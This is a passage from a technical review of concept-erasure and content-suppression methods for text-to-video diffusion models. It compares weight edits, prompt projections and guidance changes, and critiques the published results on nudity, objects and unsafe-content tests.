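Here $\rho$ is a constant that keeps the edit close to the original weights. If $\rho$ is small, the edit maps the bare word "parachute" ($x = c$) almost exactly to its replacement. A phrase whose vector has the same length but a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $c$ receives only 60 per cent of the shift. To cover more phrasings, Li and colleagues replace $c$ with an average over the bare name and four motion phrases.

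The formula explains why some of the concept survives, but not why it would survive in only part of a clip. The motion words would have to matter more in some frames than in others. They may, because each video patch weighs the prompt's tokens with its own query, so a patch of moving canopy could draw more on "drifting" than a patch of still sky. FADE's main ablation doesn't test this because it never removes the motion phrases alone.

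A concept can also return late because the prompt introduces it late, as with the skydiver who opens a parachute halfway through. But this can't be the main reason concepts return under Fan and colleagues' full method. When they kept only the nudity prompts whose unedited clips show the target in the first frame, the drift rate fell only from 7.18 to 6.32 per cent. So in most of the returns, the method had removed the concept from the opening, where it would otherwise have appeared, but the concept came back later.

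### Cleaning only the first frame

The closest thing to a causal test comes from a reduced version of EraseAnything++. The full method trains the model to keep the concept out of the first frame and then applies further training losses to all frames. Fan and colleagues removed the all-frame losses. The table shows the share of clips that began without the concept but later showed it, with T2VUnlearning, which treats every frame alike, for comparison.

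| Test on Open-Sora | First frame only | T2VUnlearning | Full EraseAnything++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, detailed prompts | 23.57% | 7.86% | 7.18% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 10.91% | 4.42% | 3.76% |
| Objects, classifier's first guess | 24.38% | 8.63% | 6.71% |
| Objects, any of its first five | 15.26% | 5.74% | 3.89% |

The first-frame version produces clips that open without the erased concept almost as often as the full method does (88.2 against 90.6 per cent), but the concept returns later about three to four times as often. A clean opening is not enough to keep the rest of the clip clean, so a tester who checks only the opening will badly overrate such a model.

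The experiment can't support Fan and colleagues' further conclusion that fine-tuning the temporal pathway is important, because the reduced version differs from the full one in several ways at once. It lacks the loss that steers every frame away from the concept, the penalty on attention to the concept's words in every frame, and the losses that protect other content over the whole clip. Its later frames may show the concept because nothing in the training penalised it there. T2VUnlearning doesn't treat the first frame specially or use a separate propagation stage, but the drift rates in its column are much closer to those of the full method than to those of the first-frame version. Training on all the frames therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in drift.

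Prompts that introduce the concept after the first frame could also account for much of the 23.57 per cent drift rate for nudity. If about 88 in 100 nudity clips start clean, that rate means roughly 21 of them drift. In the unedited model, 32 per cent of these prompts introduce nudity after the first frame. If the first-frame version failed to block two-thirds of those, they would produce the whole figure without nudity returning to any clip from which it had been erased. This explanation is less likely for objects, because nearly every prompt that introduces the object late would have to leak. Fan and colleagues split the drift rate by first appearance for the full method only, so readers can't test this explanation with the published numbers.

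The description "first frame only" is a little misleading, because the training changes weights that the network uses for every frame, so it can also remove the concept from later frames that the loss did not cover. It evidently did, since about 72 per cent of this version's clips stay clean from start to finish. At most 35 per cent of the unedited model's clips can be clean throughout, because the concept appears in 65 per cent of its frames on average over the same four tests. The improvement could have reached the later frames through the shared weights, through attention to the clean first frame, or both.

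Fan and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on all frames but without the extra losses on the first. In the one example they show, the concept appears immediately and then persists, but they give no rates. They interpret this as a leak spreading from the first frame, though an edit that is too weak everywhere would look the same.

None of these four studies isolated the effect of attention, which would require blocking only the exchange between frames during generation and leaving the erased model's weights unchanged. If the concept then returned late in the clip less often, attention would be carrying it between frames; if it returned more often, attention to frames without the concept would have been suppressing it.

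### Clip length

All of these measurements come from short clips, the longest of which are Fan and colleagues' at 129 frames. Clip length matters most when the erased concept builds up slowly. If the nudity score under negative prompting kept rising at the fastest rate its variance allows, it would gain about 0.11 over 129 frames instead of 0.04 over 49, but it might equally level off.

The length of the training clips may also matter. Li and colleagues train their adapters on 17-frame clips but use them to generate 81 frames, stretching the schedule learned over five latent frames to cover 21. A leak that develops only in longer clips would not have appeared during training. They leave longer clips and models that generate video sequentially to future work. In sequential models, a frame that leaks the concept becomes part of the input for everything generated after it.

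## Carrying an image-model erasure method over to video

To erase concepts from video models, researchers began with methods for image generators. Three of these, ESD, UCE and MACE, date from 2023 and 2024 and appear throughout the video literature, though now mostly as baselines or parts of newer methods. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still includes ESD and UCE among its baselines for image models.

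### The image recipes

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which fine-tunes a model until naming the concept steers the picture away from it. They keep a frozen copy of the original model. At each training step, the model being tuned partly denoises an image from the concept's name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without. The tuned model learns to match a combination of the two:

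$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon^*(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(z_t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t)]$$

Here $\epsilon^*$ is the frozen model's prediction, $\epsilon_\theta$ the tuned model's, $z_t$ the partly denoised image, $c$ the concept's name and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. The bracketed term is the concept's contribution to the prediction, the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies.

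In the earlier guidance example, the original model predicts 0.20 without the name and 0.30 with it. At $\eta = 1$, the training target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If training succeeds, the erased model produces 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.30 at a guidance scale of 5, compared with 0.70 for the original. Guidance then amplifies the push away from the concept.

ESD has two common variants. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, which suits an artist's style because the style usually appears only when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u tunes all the other layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity and objects. They trained ten ESD-u models on Stable Diffusion, each to erase one object class. On average, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent, but recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to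 63.2 per cent. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2 per cent of images after erasure, in some cases because the model had removed the crosses but kept the buildings. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the removal of nudity from 83 to 92 per cent, but also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7 to 34 per cent.

UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which a partly overlapping team published in 2024, needs no training. It edits each matrix $W$ that turns text vectors into keys or values in cross-attention, as in the earlier single-target formula. For several targets $c_i$, harmless replacements $c_i^*$ (the anchors) and phrases to protect $p_j$, Li and colleagues write UCE as choosing the new matrix $W'$ that minimises

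$$s_e\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^*\rVert^2 + s_p\sum_j \lVert W'p_j - Wp_j\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W' - W\rVert^2$$

The first term makes "parachute" produce the keys and values of, say, "sky". The second keeps the keys and values of the protected phrases as they were, and the third keeps the whole matrix close to the original, which makes this a ridge regression. The constants $s_e$, $s_p$ and $\lambda$ set the relative weights of the terms. Since every term is quadratic, one matrix inversion gives the exact solution. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) reports that UCE took about one second on Stable Diffusion, while ESD took about 4,500 seconds.

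MACE (Mass Concept Erasure, 2024) is designed to erase many concepts at once. It starts with a closed-form edit of cross-attention, then trains a low-rank adapter for each concept and fuses the adapters into one model. In the comparison by Das Biswas and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Ring-A-Bell attack prompts produced nudity 83.1 per cent of the time with the unedited model, 52.8 per cent with ESD, 33.1 per cent with UCE and 7.6 per cent with MACE.

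### Borrowing an edited text encoder

The first transfer to video, Liu and Tan's *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models*, changed the text encoder and left the video network unmodified. It relied on LaVie, a U-Net video model, having the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the encoder loses the meaning of "Snoopy" in the image model, it should lose it in the video model too.

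They generated four images of the target with the image model, then adjusted the encoder over five passes so that the image model became worse at denoising those images when given the target's name. This took about 100 seconds on an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card. They then put the altered encoder into LaVie.

Liu and Tan tried erasing Snoopy, Van Gogh's style, the Eiffel Tower and Elon Musk, and each target disappeared in their example clips. Snoopy became the shadow of a wolf. With two training images instead of four, the Eiffel Tower turned into an electricity pylon. After they erased only the musical sense of "jazz", the model still showed a person dancing jazz. But erasing the Eiffel Tower also turned Tokyo Tower into an ordinary building.

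The evaluation included no scores, so the examples don't show how often the erasure works or whether an erased target reappears in a few frames. The method also can't erase a particular dance routine, because still images don't capture it.

The shortcut works only if the image model and the video model use the same text encoder with identical weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, so an edit to its encoder can't be carried over to CogVideoX, Open-Sora or Wan. In HunyuanVideo, the edit would change at most the overall summary of the prompt, not the detailed text features. Even where the encoders match, anyone who has the video model's files can undo the erasure by loading the original encoder, which is public.

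### Direct ports to Wan2.1

Li and colleagues applied the image recipes directly to the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, erasing all the test objects from a single model. The concept score below is the average raw score over all frames. FVD is the Fréchet Video Distance on neutral prompts, so a rise means damage to clips unrelated to the targets.

| Method | Concept score | Share removed | FVD | Rise in FVD |
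|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Wan2.1 | 77.8 | – | 147.3 | – |
| UCE | 71.6 | 8% | 181.2 | 23% |
| ESD-x | 66.4 | 15% | 220.7 | 50% |
| ESD-u | 63.5 | 18% | 253.9 | 72% |
| MACE | 54.0 | 31% | 210.1 | 43% |

This failure is more basic than temporal leakage. The average scores are so high that the ported methods evidently left the objects in much of the footage. They also degraded unrelated clips.

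ESD-u's 63.5 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 12.6 per cent it reached on Stable Diffusion, even though the unedited models start at almost the same level. The image test used a separate model for each object and a classifier with a thousand classes to choose from. Li and colleagues restricted their classifier to ten classes, and the English springer is the only dog among them. If an erased model drew a beagle instead, the thousand-class test would probably record a success, while the ten-class test could still score the beagle as a springer. Li and colleagues also list FADE's settings in detail but not those of the ports, so readers can't tell how carefully they tuned the ports.

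### Why the ports might fail

According to Li and colleagues, the prompt reaches the video in Wan2.1 only through the key and value matrices of the model's cross-attention. UCE and ESD-x therefore had the same kind of layer to edit as in an image model. A lack of separate cross-attention, which would leave both methods with nothing to edit, can't explain the results on Wan2.1.

The explanation is more convincing for CogVideoX, where text and video tokens share the same key and value matrices. Editing those matrices to target the word "parachute" also changes how video patches exchange information.

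ESD-u may cause this damage because it tunes the layers outside cross-attention. In Wan2.1, these are mainly the attention that links frames and a feed-forward layer that processes video tokens. Tuning them to erase one concept can easily disturb motion in any video. In pilot runs, Li and colleagues found that even a closed-form edit of the feed-forward layer over-sharpened static textures and damaged motion on neutral prompts.

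**T5 text features.** Fan and colleagues say that CLIP's embeddings are word-level while T5's are sentence-level, and that this makes it harder to identify unrelated concepts by similarity with T5. But T5 does produce a vector for each token, and Li and colleagues could tell prompts that named a concept from neutral ones by comparing individual tokens. Comparing averages over the prompt did not work.

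Wan2.1 passes the text encoder's output through a small non-linear network before cross-attention, so a direction in that output doesn't correspond to a fixed direction at the key and value matrices. A UCE port that took its concept vectors from before this network would use the wrong vectors to edit those matrices. But this could affect only UCE and the closed-form part of MACE. ESD's ports were also weak, even though ESD compares the model's predictions and does no arithmetic on text vectors.

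Fan and colleagues argue that image methods fail on video because concepts persist and interact through attention across space and time. Their own examples suggest that these methods can fail even without a time axis. They applied ESD and two other image methods to Flux, an image generator that has a transformer and T5 but no time axis, and report that the methods worked poorly there too. In Liu and Tan's examples, an encoder edit worked on LaVie, which has a time axis but keeps the older U-Net and CLIP. These comparisons rest on a few pictures and prove little, but they suggest that the newer architecture matters more than the time axis.

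ESD has no mechanism to keep ten simultaneous erasures from interfering with one another. Interference can't be the only problem, because *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* describes a port of ESD to Wan2.1 that also did poorly with a separate run for each of six motions. The training loss fell by about 97 per cent in all six runs, but the target motion weakened in only three, and biting accounts for all of the average improvement.

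The paper suggests that some of the concept survives in the prompt's contribution and that guidance then multiplies it. The earlier example shows that the remaining error can't be spread evenly across the prediction, at least if $\eta = 1$. Training starts at 0.30 with a target of 0.10, a distance of 0.20. Reducing the squared error by 97 per cent leaves a distance of about 0.035, so the tuned model predicts at most 0.135. This is below the unprompted 0.20, so guidance would still push away from the concept. Therefore, either the remaining 3 per cent of the squared error is concentrated in the part of the prediction that carries the motion, or the loss fell less on the test prompts than on the training prompts.

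### ICE, a closed-form edit for images and video

Das Biswas and colleagues designed Instant Concept Erasure (ICE) for both kinds of model. UCE redirects a concept to an anchor, whereas ICE removes the concept's directions from the text vectors. The edit takes about two seconds on Stable Diffusion and adds nothing to generation time. It has five steps:

1. Put the concept into three to five short templates, such as "photo of" followed by its name, and collect the token vectors from the text encoder. Do the same for the content to preserve, which by default is just the empty prompt.
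2. Apply singular value decomposition to each set. This gives perpendicular directions $u_i$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. Weight each direction by $\omega_i = 2\sigma_i/(\sigma_i + \sigma_{\max})$, so that the strongest gets 1 and one a third as strong gets 0.5.
3. Combine the weighted directions into a matrix $P_e = \sum_i \omega_i u_i u_i^\top$ for the concept, and build $P_p$ in the same way for the preserved content.
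4. Compute their overlap, $P_\cap = 2P_e(P_e + P_p)^\dagger P_p$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix).
5. Form $P_{\mathrm{ice}} = P_e(I + P_\cap P_\cap^\top)^{-1}$ and change the layer's weights so that a text vector $x$ has the same effect as $x(I - P_{\mathrm{ice}})$ had before.

The last formula is the exact minimum of a sum of two penalties, one for missing part of the concept and one for removing anything in the overlap.

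Suppose only the concept uses a direction, at full weight. The overlap there is 0, so $P_{\mathrm{ice}} = 1$ and ICE removes the whole component. If the preserved content also uses that direction at full weight, the overlap is 2 × 1 × ½ × 1 = 1, so $P_{\mathrm{ice}}$ = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and ICE removes half of what the two share. In their supplement, Das Biswas and colleagues instead write the operator as $P_e - P_\cap$, which would be 0 in this second case, and describe the shared part as untouched. Only the formula that gives 0.5 follows from their objective.

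The overlap formula also detects only directions that both sets contain exactly. Two lines at an angle of 10 degrees have no direction in common, so their overlap is zero, and the term does not protect meanings that are merely similar. Removing the term in Stable Diffusion still lowered accuracy on the preserved classes from 80.3 to 69.5 per cent. This effect may come from CLIP's start-of-prompt marker, which has the same vector in every prompt. T5 has no such marker, and this ablation covers only the image model.

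ICE is adapted to video by changing which layer it edits. It edits the key and value matrices in U-Net image models, but in CogVideoX it edits the layer that processes the text vectors before they join the video tokens. This avoids editing matrices that text and video tokens share. The altered text vectors then affect every frame and denoising step, with no adjustment for frames where the concept is stronger.

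### ICE's results

On Stable Diffusion, ICE reduced recognition of the erased object from 78.2 to 1.3 per cent without harming the other classes. Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time against ICE and 7.6 per cent against MACE, although MACE did better on two of the other four prompt sets. *CURE* (2025), an earlier edit for image models by the same three authors, was already nearly as resistant to Ring-A-Bell prompts, at 1.3 per cent. They leave CURE's general image-quality scores blank on the grounds that its code isn't public, although CURE is their own method.

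The table gives the main video results in per cent, with T2VUnlearning for comparison. Lower is better except in the second row.

| Test | Unedited | T2VUnlearning | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object is the first guess, CogVideoX-2B | 78.38 | 7.62 | 6.90 |
| Other objects still recognised, CogVideoX-2B | 78.38 | 54.03 | 75.41 |
| Nudity, detailed prompts, CogVideoX-2B | 57.10 | 19.73 | 11.25 |
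| Nudity, detailed prompts, CogVideoX-5B | 61.80 | 16.47 | 8.75 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-2B | 30.25 | 6.97 | 7.84 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-5B | 42.50 | 2.74 | 2.98 |
| Five kinds of unsafe content, CogVideoX-5B | 79.56 | 39.77 | 39.34 |

The two methods erase objects about equally well, but ICE preserves other content better. ICE is clearly better on detailed nudity prompts and slightly worse on Ring-A-Bell.

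The object figures are shares of frames, and the nudity figures probably are too. None of ICE's figures is low enough to rule out the concept leaking into at least one frame of every 49-frame clip, and Das Biswas and colleagues report no peak scores or per-frame curves. They check preservation with scores for object class and subject consistency, but a clip with no motion could score well on both.

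The last row is the weakest result. GPT-4o judged nearly two in five clips unsafe, based on 16 frames from each. In the supplement's table, T2VUnlearning has a lower rate on violence (35.50 against 36.50 per cent) and SAFREE has a lower rate on sexual content (30.30 against 39.30), contrary to the supplement's claim that the method has the lowest rate in all five categories.

ICE also appears to erase identities. On CogVideoX-2B, the average similarity to the target was 0.10 for erased identities and 0.83 for preserved ones. However, similarity was measured with ArcFace, a method from human face recognition, and two of the four identities were cartoon characters, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob.

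ICE and UCE are both closed-form edits to the text pathway, but ICE leaves the object in 6.90 per cent of frames on CogVideoX-2B, while the UCE port leaves an average score of 71.6 on Wan2.1. Most of this difference could come from the backbone, the number of targets, the classifier and the quality of the port rather than from ICE's formula. T2VUnlearning appears in both comparisons and shows almost the same gap, with 7.62 per cent on CogVideoX-2B when erasing one target at a time and 65.7 on Wan2.1 when erasing all the targets together.

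The failed ports are thus weak evidence that image-model methods can't work on video, and ICE's scores don't guarantee that it would work on Wan2.1. A developer can test a method quickly by erasing a single target concept on the intended backbone, since the closed-form part of FADE, which uses UCE's solver, took Li and colleagues about a minute on Wan2.1.

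## Suppressing a concept while the clip is being generated

A developer can also suppress a concept while the model generates the clip, without changing the model's weights. The simplest method, negative prompting, changes one input to the guidance formula. SAFREE edits the prompt's text vectors, and VideoEraser combines a similar edit with a new guidance term.

### Negative prompting

Negative prompting puts the target concept $c$ in place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

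$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c) + w\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t, c)]$$

*VSF* (2025) gives the same formula for models that predict velocity. The sampler still makes two predictions per step, so generation takes no longer.

In the earlier example, the network predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with one. Suppose it predicts 0.28 for "parachute" alone. Ordinary guidance at $w = 5$ gives 0.70. Negative prompting gives 0.28 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.38, so it removes most of the push towards the parachute.

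The weakness is in the first term. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) points out that the formula uses the concept's prediction both as the starting point and as the comparison. If the prompt asks for little besides a parachute, its prediction nearly equals the concept's, so the difference in the bracket is close to zero and the result is about 0.28, which is still the prediction for a parachute, only without amplification. Xu and colleagues warn that an attacker can craft a prompt to produce exactly this match.

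The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when it is applied. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) summarises earlier findings on image models, in which a negative prompt in the middle steps removed the unwanted feature, while one in the late steps did almost nothing. A negative prompt in the early steps alone could even add the feature to an image that would not have contained it.

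### SAFREE

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, edit the prompt's vectors. The user lists keywords for the concept, such as "nudity" and "sexual acts", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. These vectors are the columns of a matrix $C$, and $P_C = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$ projects any vector onto the space they span. SAFREE then takes four steps:

1. Find the risky tokens. Mask each token in turn, average the vectors of the remaining prompt into $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, and measure its distance from the concept space, $\lVert (I - P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i} \rVert$. A token is risky if masking it leaves the prompt over 1 per cent further from the concept than masking the other tokens does on average.
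2. Replace each risky token's vector $p_i$ with $P_I(I - P_C)\,p_i$. The bracket removes the concept. $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages from the first step, to keep it close to the original prompt.
3. Use the edited prompt only up to denoising step $t' = 10 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1 - \cos(p, p_{\mathrm{proj}}))$, rounded, where $p_{\mathrm{proj}}$ is the projected prompt. The more the projection changes the prompt, the longer the edit lasts.
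4. Compare the network's features under the original and edited prompts in the Fourier domain, and shrink the low-frequency components (broad layout and colour) that are stronger under the edited prompt. This is what the formula does, although the accompanying text describes shrinking the weaker ones.

The method's third step can adapt only within a narrow range. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the rounded limit is always between 5 and 9. In a 50-step run, the original prompt therefore still guides at least 40 steps, and the method depends on the first few steps to keep the concept out.

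Most of the method's effect comes from the projection. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the projection alone reduced the success rate of P4D, a set of attack prompts, from 98.7 to 41.7 per cent, and the full method reduced it to 38.4 per cent.

Yoon and colleagues applied SAFREE to two video generators, ZeroScope and CogVideoX-5B, without adding a component for the time axis. They used 296 unsafe prompts from SafeSora and had GPT-4o judge 16 frames per clip. Averaged over five categories, the share of output judged unsafe fell from 67.8 to 43.1 per cent on ZeroScope and from 79.6 to 51.6 per cent on CogVideoX-5B. On CogVideoX-5B, it fell from 75.8 to 30.3 per cent for sexual content but only from 73.3 to 64.4 per cent for racism. SAFREE uses the same edited prompt for every frame, which may contribute to the flicker in its parachute curves.

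### How VideoEraser edits the prompt

VideoEraser's first stage closely follows SAFREE, but represents the concept by a single vector $e_c$, the average of its token vectors, and the prompt by a single average $e_p$. With $P_c$ as the projection onto $e_c$, a token counts as a trigger if masking it moves the prompt at least 1 per cent further from the concept:

$$\frac{\lVert (I - P_c)\,e_p^{\setminus i} \rVert}{\lVert (I - P_c)\,e_p \rVert} \ge 1 + \alpha, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

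As a two-dimensional example, suppose the horizontal axis is the concept "parachute", the vertical axis is everything else, and masking a token drops its vector from the average. The distance from the concept is then the vertical coordinate.

| Token masked | Its vector | Average of the rest | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| parachute | (3, 1) | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
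| above | (0, 2) | (1.5, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| meadow | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Only "parachute" passes the threshold. VideoEraser removes its concept component, which turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), and then projects the result onto the prompt's average (1, 2). This gives (0.4, 0.8).

The second projection brings some of the concept back, because the prompt's average still contains it. In two dimensions, the returning component can be up to half as large as what the first projection left. The second projection also turns every trigger token into a multiple of the same vector, so different trigger words point the same way. SAFREE projects onto a space with more dimensions, which can keep those words distinct.

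Long prompts make triggers harder to find. If the other tokens still average (0, 2.5) but there are $n$ tokens in all, the ratio for "parachute" is $2.5/(2.5 - 1.5/n)$. It drops below 1.01 once the prompt has more than 60 tokens, and the edit then misses the word. SAFREE's test weakens in a similar way. The exact number is only illustrative, because real encoders recompute every vector when a token changes. Video systems often expand prompts to such lengths, but Xu and colleagues tested object erasure with short prompts like "a video of a garbage truck".

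### How VideoEraser guides the denoising

The second stage keeps the unprompted prediction as its starting point and subtracts the concept separately. With $p'$ for the edited prompt and $f$ for the frame:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}^f = \epsilon(z_t^f) + w\,\big[\epsilon(z_t^f, p') - \epsilon(z_t^f) - \mu\,(\epsilon(z_t^f, c) - \epsilon(z_t^f))\big]$$

In the running example, with the prompt's prediction left at 0.30, $\mu = 1$ gives 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.30. The strength $\mu$ changes during generation:

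$$\mu = \frac{t}{T} \cdot \frac{w_0}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} \big|\epsilon(z_t^f, p') - \epsilon(z_t^f, c)\big|, \qquad w_0 = 1000$$

Here $t$ counts the $T$ denoising steps starting from the noisiest, which is the reverse of the direction Xu and colleagues use when they introduce diffusion models. If the average difference exceeds a threshold $\theta = 1$, $\mu$ is zero.

For consistency from step to step, the factor $t/T$ starts the suppression at zero and increases it gradually, so that it doesn't disturb the layout that the early steps establish. A momentum term also carries part of each correction into later steps. For consistency from frame to frame, the formula averages the difference over all $F$ frames and gives every frame the same multiplier $\mu$. The subtracted direction still differs between frames, but a frame in which the concept is unusually strong doesn't get a larger multiplier.

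Because $\mu$ grows with the difference between prompt and concept, a prompt that matches the concept exactly is not suppressed at all. In the example, the result would be 0.20 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.60, compared with 0.28 under negative prompting. As Xu and colleagues argue, $\mu$ keeps an attacker from cancelling the guidance by matching the prompt to the concept, but whenever $\mu$ is below 1, the remaining guidance points towards the concept.

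The large $w_0$ limits the problem. If the bars in the formula mean an average absolute difference, a difference of 0.002 halfway through gives $\mu$ = 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.002 = 1, which is enough to cancel the push. The first stage probably creates at least that much difference when it detects the trigger.

On the same reading, the threshold $\theta$ would hardly ever exempt an unrelated prompt from suppression. Two independent samples of standard noise differ by only 1.13 on average, and two predictions of the same noise should be much closer than that.

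### What Xu and colleagues measured

Their main tests used 16-frame AnimateDiff clips and covered four tasks: ten objects, five painters' styles, five celebrities, and the same five categories of unsafe content as in Yoon and colleagues' video test. The figures below are percentages. The object figures are the classifier's average probability over frames, and the celebrity figures are the share of clips in which the person is the detector's first guess. GPT-4o judged styles by choosing among the five painters, and it scored each clip from 0 to 100 for unsafe content.

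| Content detected | Unedited | SAFREE | Negative prompting | VideoEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object | 77.42 | 44.97 | 10.92 | 3.45 |
| Erased style | 93.00 | 69.00 | 70.00 | 55.00 |
| Erased celebrity | 59.60 | 51.80 | 10.80 | 5.00 |
| Unsafe content | 72.94 | 48.90 | 68.77 | 37.87 |
| Other objects | 71.83 | 44.55 | 58.99 | 60.10 |
| Other styles | 90.00 | 83.90 | 85.05 | 85.20 |
| Other celebrities | 63.33 | 44.93 | 42.52 | 48.27 |

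VideoEraser has the lowest average on all four erasure tasks. Xu and colleagues report a 46 per cent average reduction "compared to baselines", which appears to mean the average of SAFREE and negative prompting rather than the unedited model. VideoEraser's mean over the four tasks is 25.3, compared with 53.7 for SAFREE, 40.1 for negative prompting and 75.7 for the unedited model. Its mean is therefore 46 per cent below the average of SAFREE and negative prompting, 37 per cent below negative prompting alone, the stronger of the two, and 67 per cent below the unedited model.

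VideoEraser leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it still reduced recognition of other objects by about a sixth and of other celebrities by about a quarter. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it works better on concrete targets than on styles or nudity, as the table shows. They measured visual quality but not the amount of motion in a clip, and Fan and colleagues later found the motion weak.

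For attack prompts, Xu and colleagues report the share of clips in which the erased concept appears in at least one frame. In the nudity tests, a clip failed if NudeNet gave an exposed body part a score above 0.6 in any frame. Across seven sets of attack prompts, 55.6 to 95.8 per cent of the unedited model's clips failed, compared with 10.6 to 39.1 per cent with VideoEraser. On every set, fewer clips failed with VideoEraser than with SAFREE or negative prompting. With attack prompts for cars, a car appeared in 78 per cent of the unedited model's clips and 16 per cent of VideoEraser's.

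Xu and colleagues also tested VideoEraser on LaVie, ZeroScope, ModelScope and CogVideoX-5B, erasing chain saws and French horns. The erased object's score was at most 5.5 per cent on every model, and scores for other objects changed little. On CogVideoX-5B, both erased objects scored below 0.5 per cent, but Chen and Feng found other erased objects in more than half of frames on CogVideoX.

### Which parts of VideoEraser matter

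Xu and colleagues tested each of the two stages alone by using it to erase the concept of a garbage truck. The last column uses one set of Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts.

| Version | Garbage truck | Other objects | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 73.85% | 73.64% | 92.63% |
| Prompt edit only | 48.39% | 49.71% | 61.05% |
| Guidance only | 11.85% | 60.15% | 35.79% |
| Both | 3.86% | 58.73% | 26.32% |

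Guidance accounts for most of the erasure. The prompt edit alone damages other objects more than the full method does. This is odd, since adding more suppression should not reduce the damage, and Xu and colleagues don't explain it.

The trigger threshold $\alpha$ must also be chosen carefully. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced recognition of the erased garbage truck only slightly, from 3.86 to 3.45 per cent, but cut recognition of other objects from 58.73 to 18.32 per cent. Raising it to 0.05 increased recognition of the garbage truck to 13.19 per cent without improving recognition of the other objects.

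The only ablation of the consistency terms is a visual comparison of frames for "Elon Musk is roller skating" from AnimateDiff alone, VideoEraser without the consistency terms, and the full method. Xu and colleagues describe the full method as smoother, but they give no numbers and removed both terms together. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether the gradual increase or the shared strength helps, or whether either one reduces temporal leakage. Removing each term separately and comparing the reactivation gaps would show this.

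### Later methods and the question of timing

Chen and Feng's method, SIRUS, has the same two parts. It projects the concept out of the trigger tokens, then makes a third prediction from prompts that name the concept and subtracts the difference during sampling. It also limits the size of that correction relative to ordinary guidance, and can set the limit separately for each frame.

On CogVideoX, SIRUS succeeded on 70.4 per cent of clips and VideoEraser on 44.4 per cent, averaged over five concepts. A clip counts as a success if the concept appears in at most three of its 16 sampled frames, so these figures are a poor measure of brief leaks. On nudity alone, SAFREE and VideoEraser tied at 52 per cent. Removing the sampling correction from SIRUS reduced its success on nudity from 80 to 42 per cent, while removing the projection reduced it only to 62 per cent. This agrees with VideoEraser's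 ablation, in which correcting the predictions mattered more than editing the prompt. With the correction, however, people remained in only 78.5 per cent of the frames that originally showed them, compared with 87.9 per cent without it.

SIRUS starts suppression at full strength and fades it out, whereas VideoEraser starts at zero and increases it. Findings on negative prompts in image generation give some support to starting late, but the early steps also determine where a large object goes. SIRUS's better results don't show that its schedule is better, because the methods differ in too many other ways.

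In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) generate clips, label them safe or unsafe with a classifier, and find the direction in the network's hidden states that best separates the two groups. During the first half of denoising, they add that direction to every token in every frame at a middle layer, without searching the prompt for trigger words. This suits a general safety filter, but a single safe-to-unsafe direction doesn't help someone who wants to erase a particular painter. They describe the method as the first training-free safety method for video models, overlooking SAFREE and VideoEraser.

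### When to use these methods

The main advantage of negative prompting, SAFREE and VideoEraser is that a developer can add or drop a concept by changing text, without training the model or keeping a separate copy of it for each concept. Different users can also have different settings. Yoon and colleagues give the example of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who find skyscrapers or deep-sea scenes distressing, concepts that nobody would want to erase for everyone.

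VideoEraser's third prediction makes every clip slower to generate. On CogVideoX-5B, generation time rose from 7.95 to 11.85 seconds per frame on one A6000 graphics card, or from 6.6 to 9.9 minutes for a 50-frame clip. A thousand such clips would take about 54 hours longer. Xu and colleagues note that a system can avoid the delay by computing the predictions in parallel, but it would still have to do the extra computation.

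It is less clear how much SAFREE slows generation. Yoon and colleagues measured 9.85 seconds per image, compared with 6.78 for a model edited with UCE, but Xu and colleagues found no slowdown on any of their five video backbones. The Fourier filter needs features computed under both prompts, which should add time, so the video version Xu and colleagues tested may not have included it.

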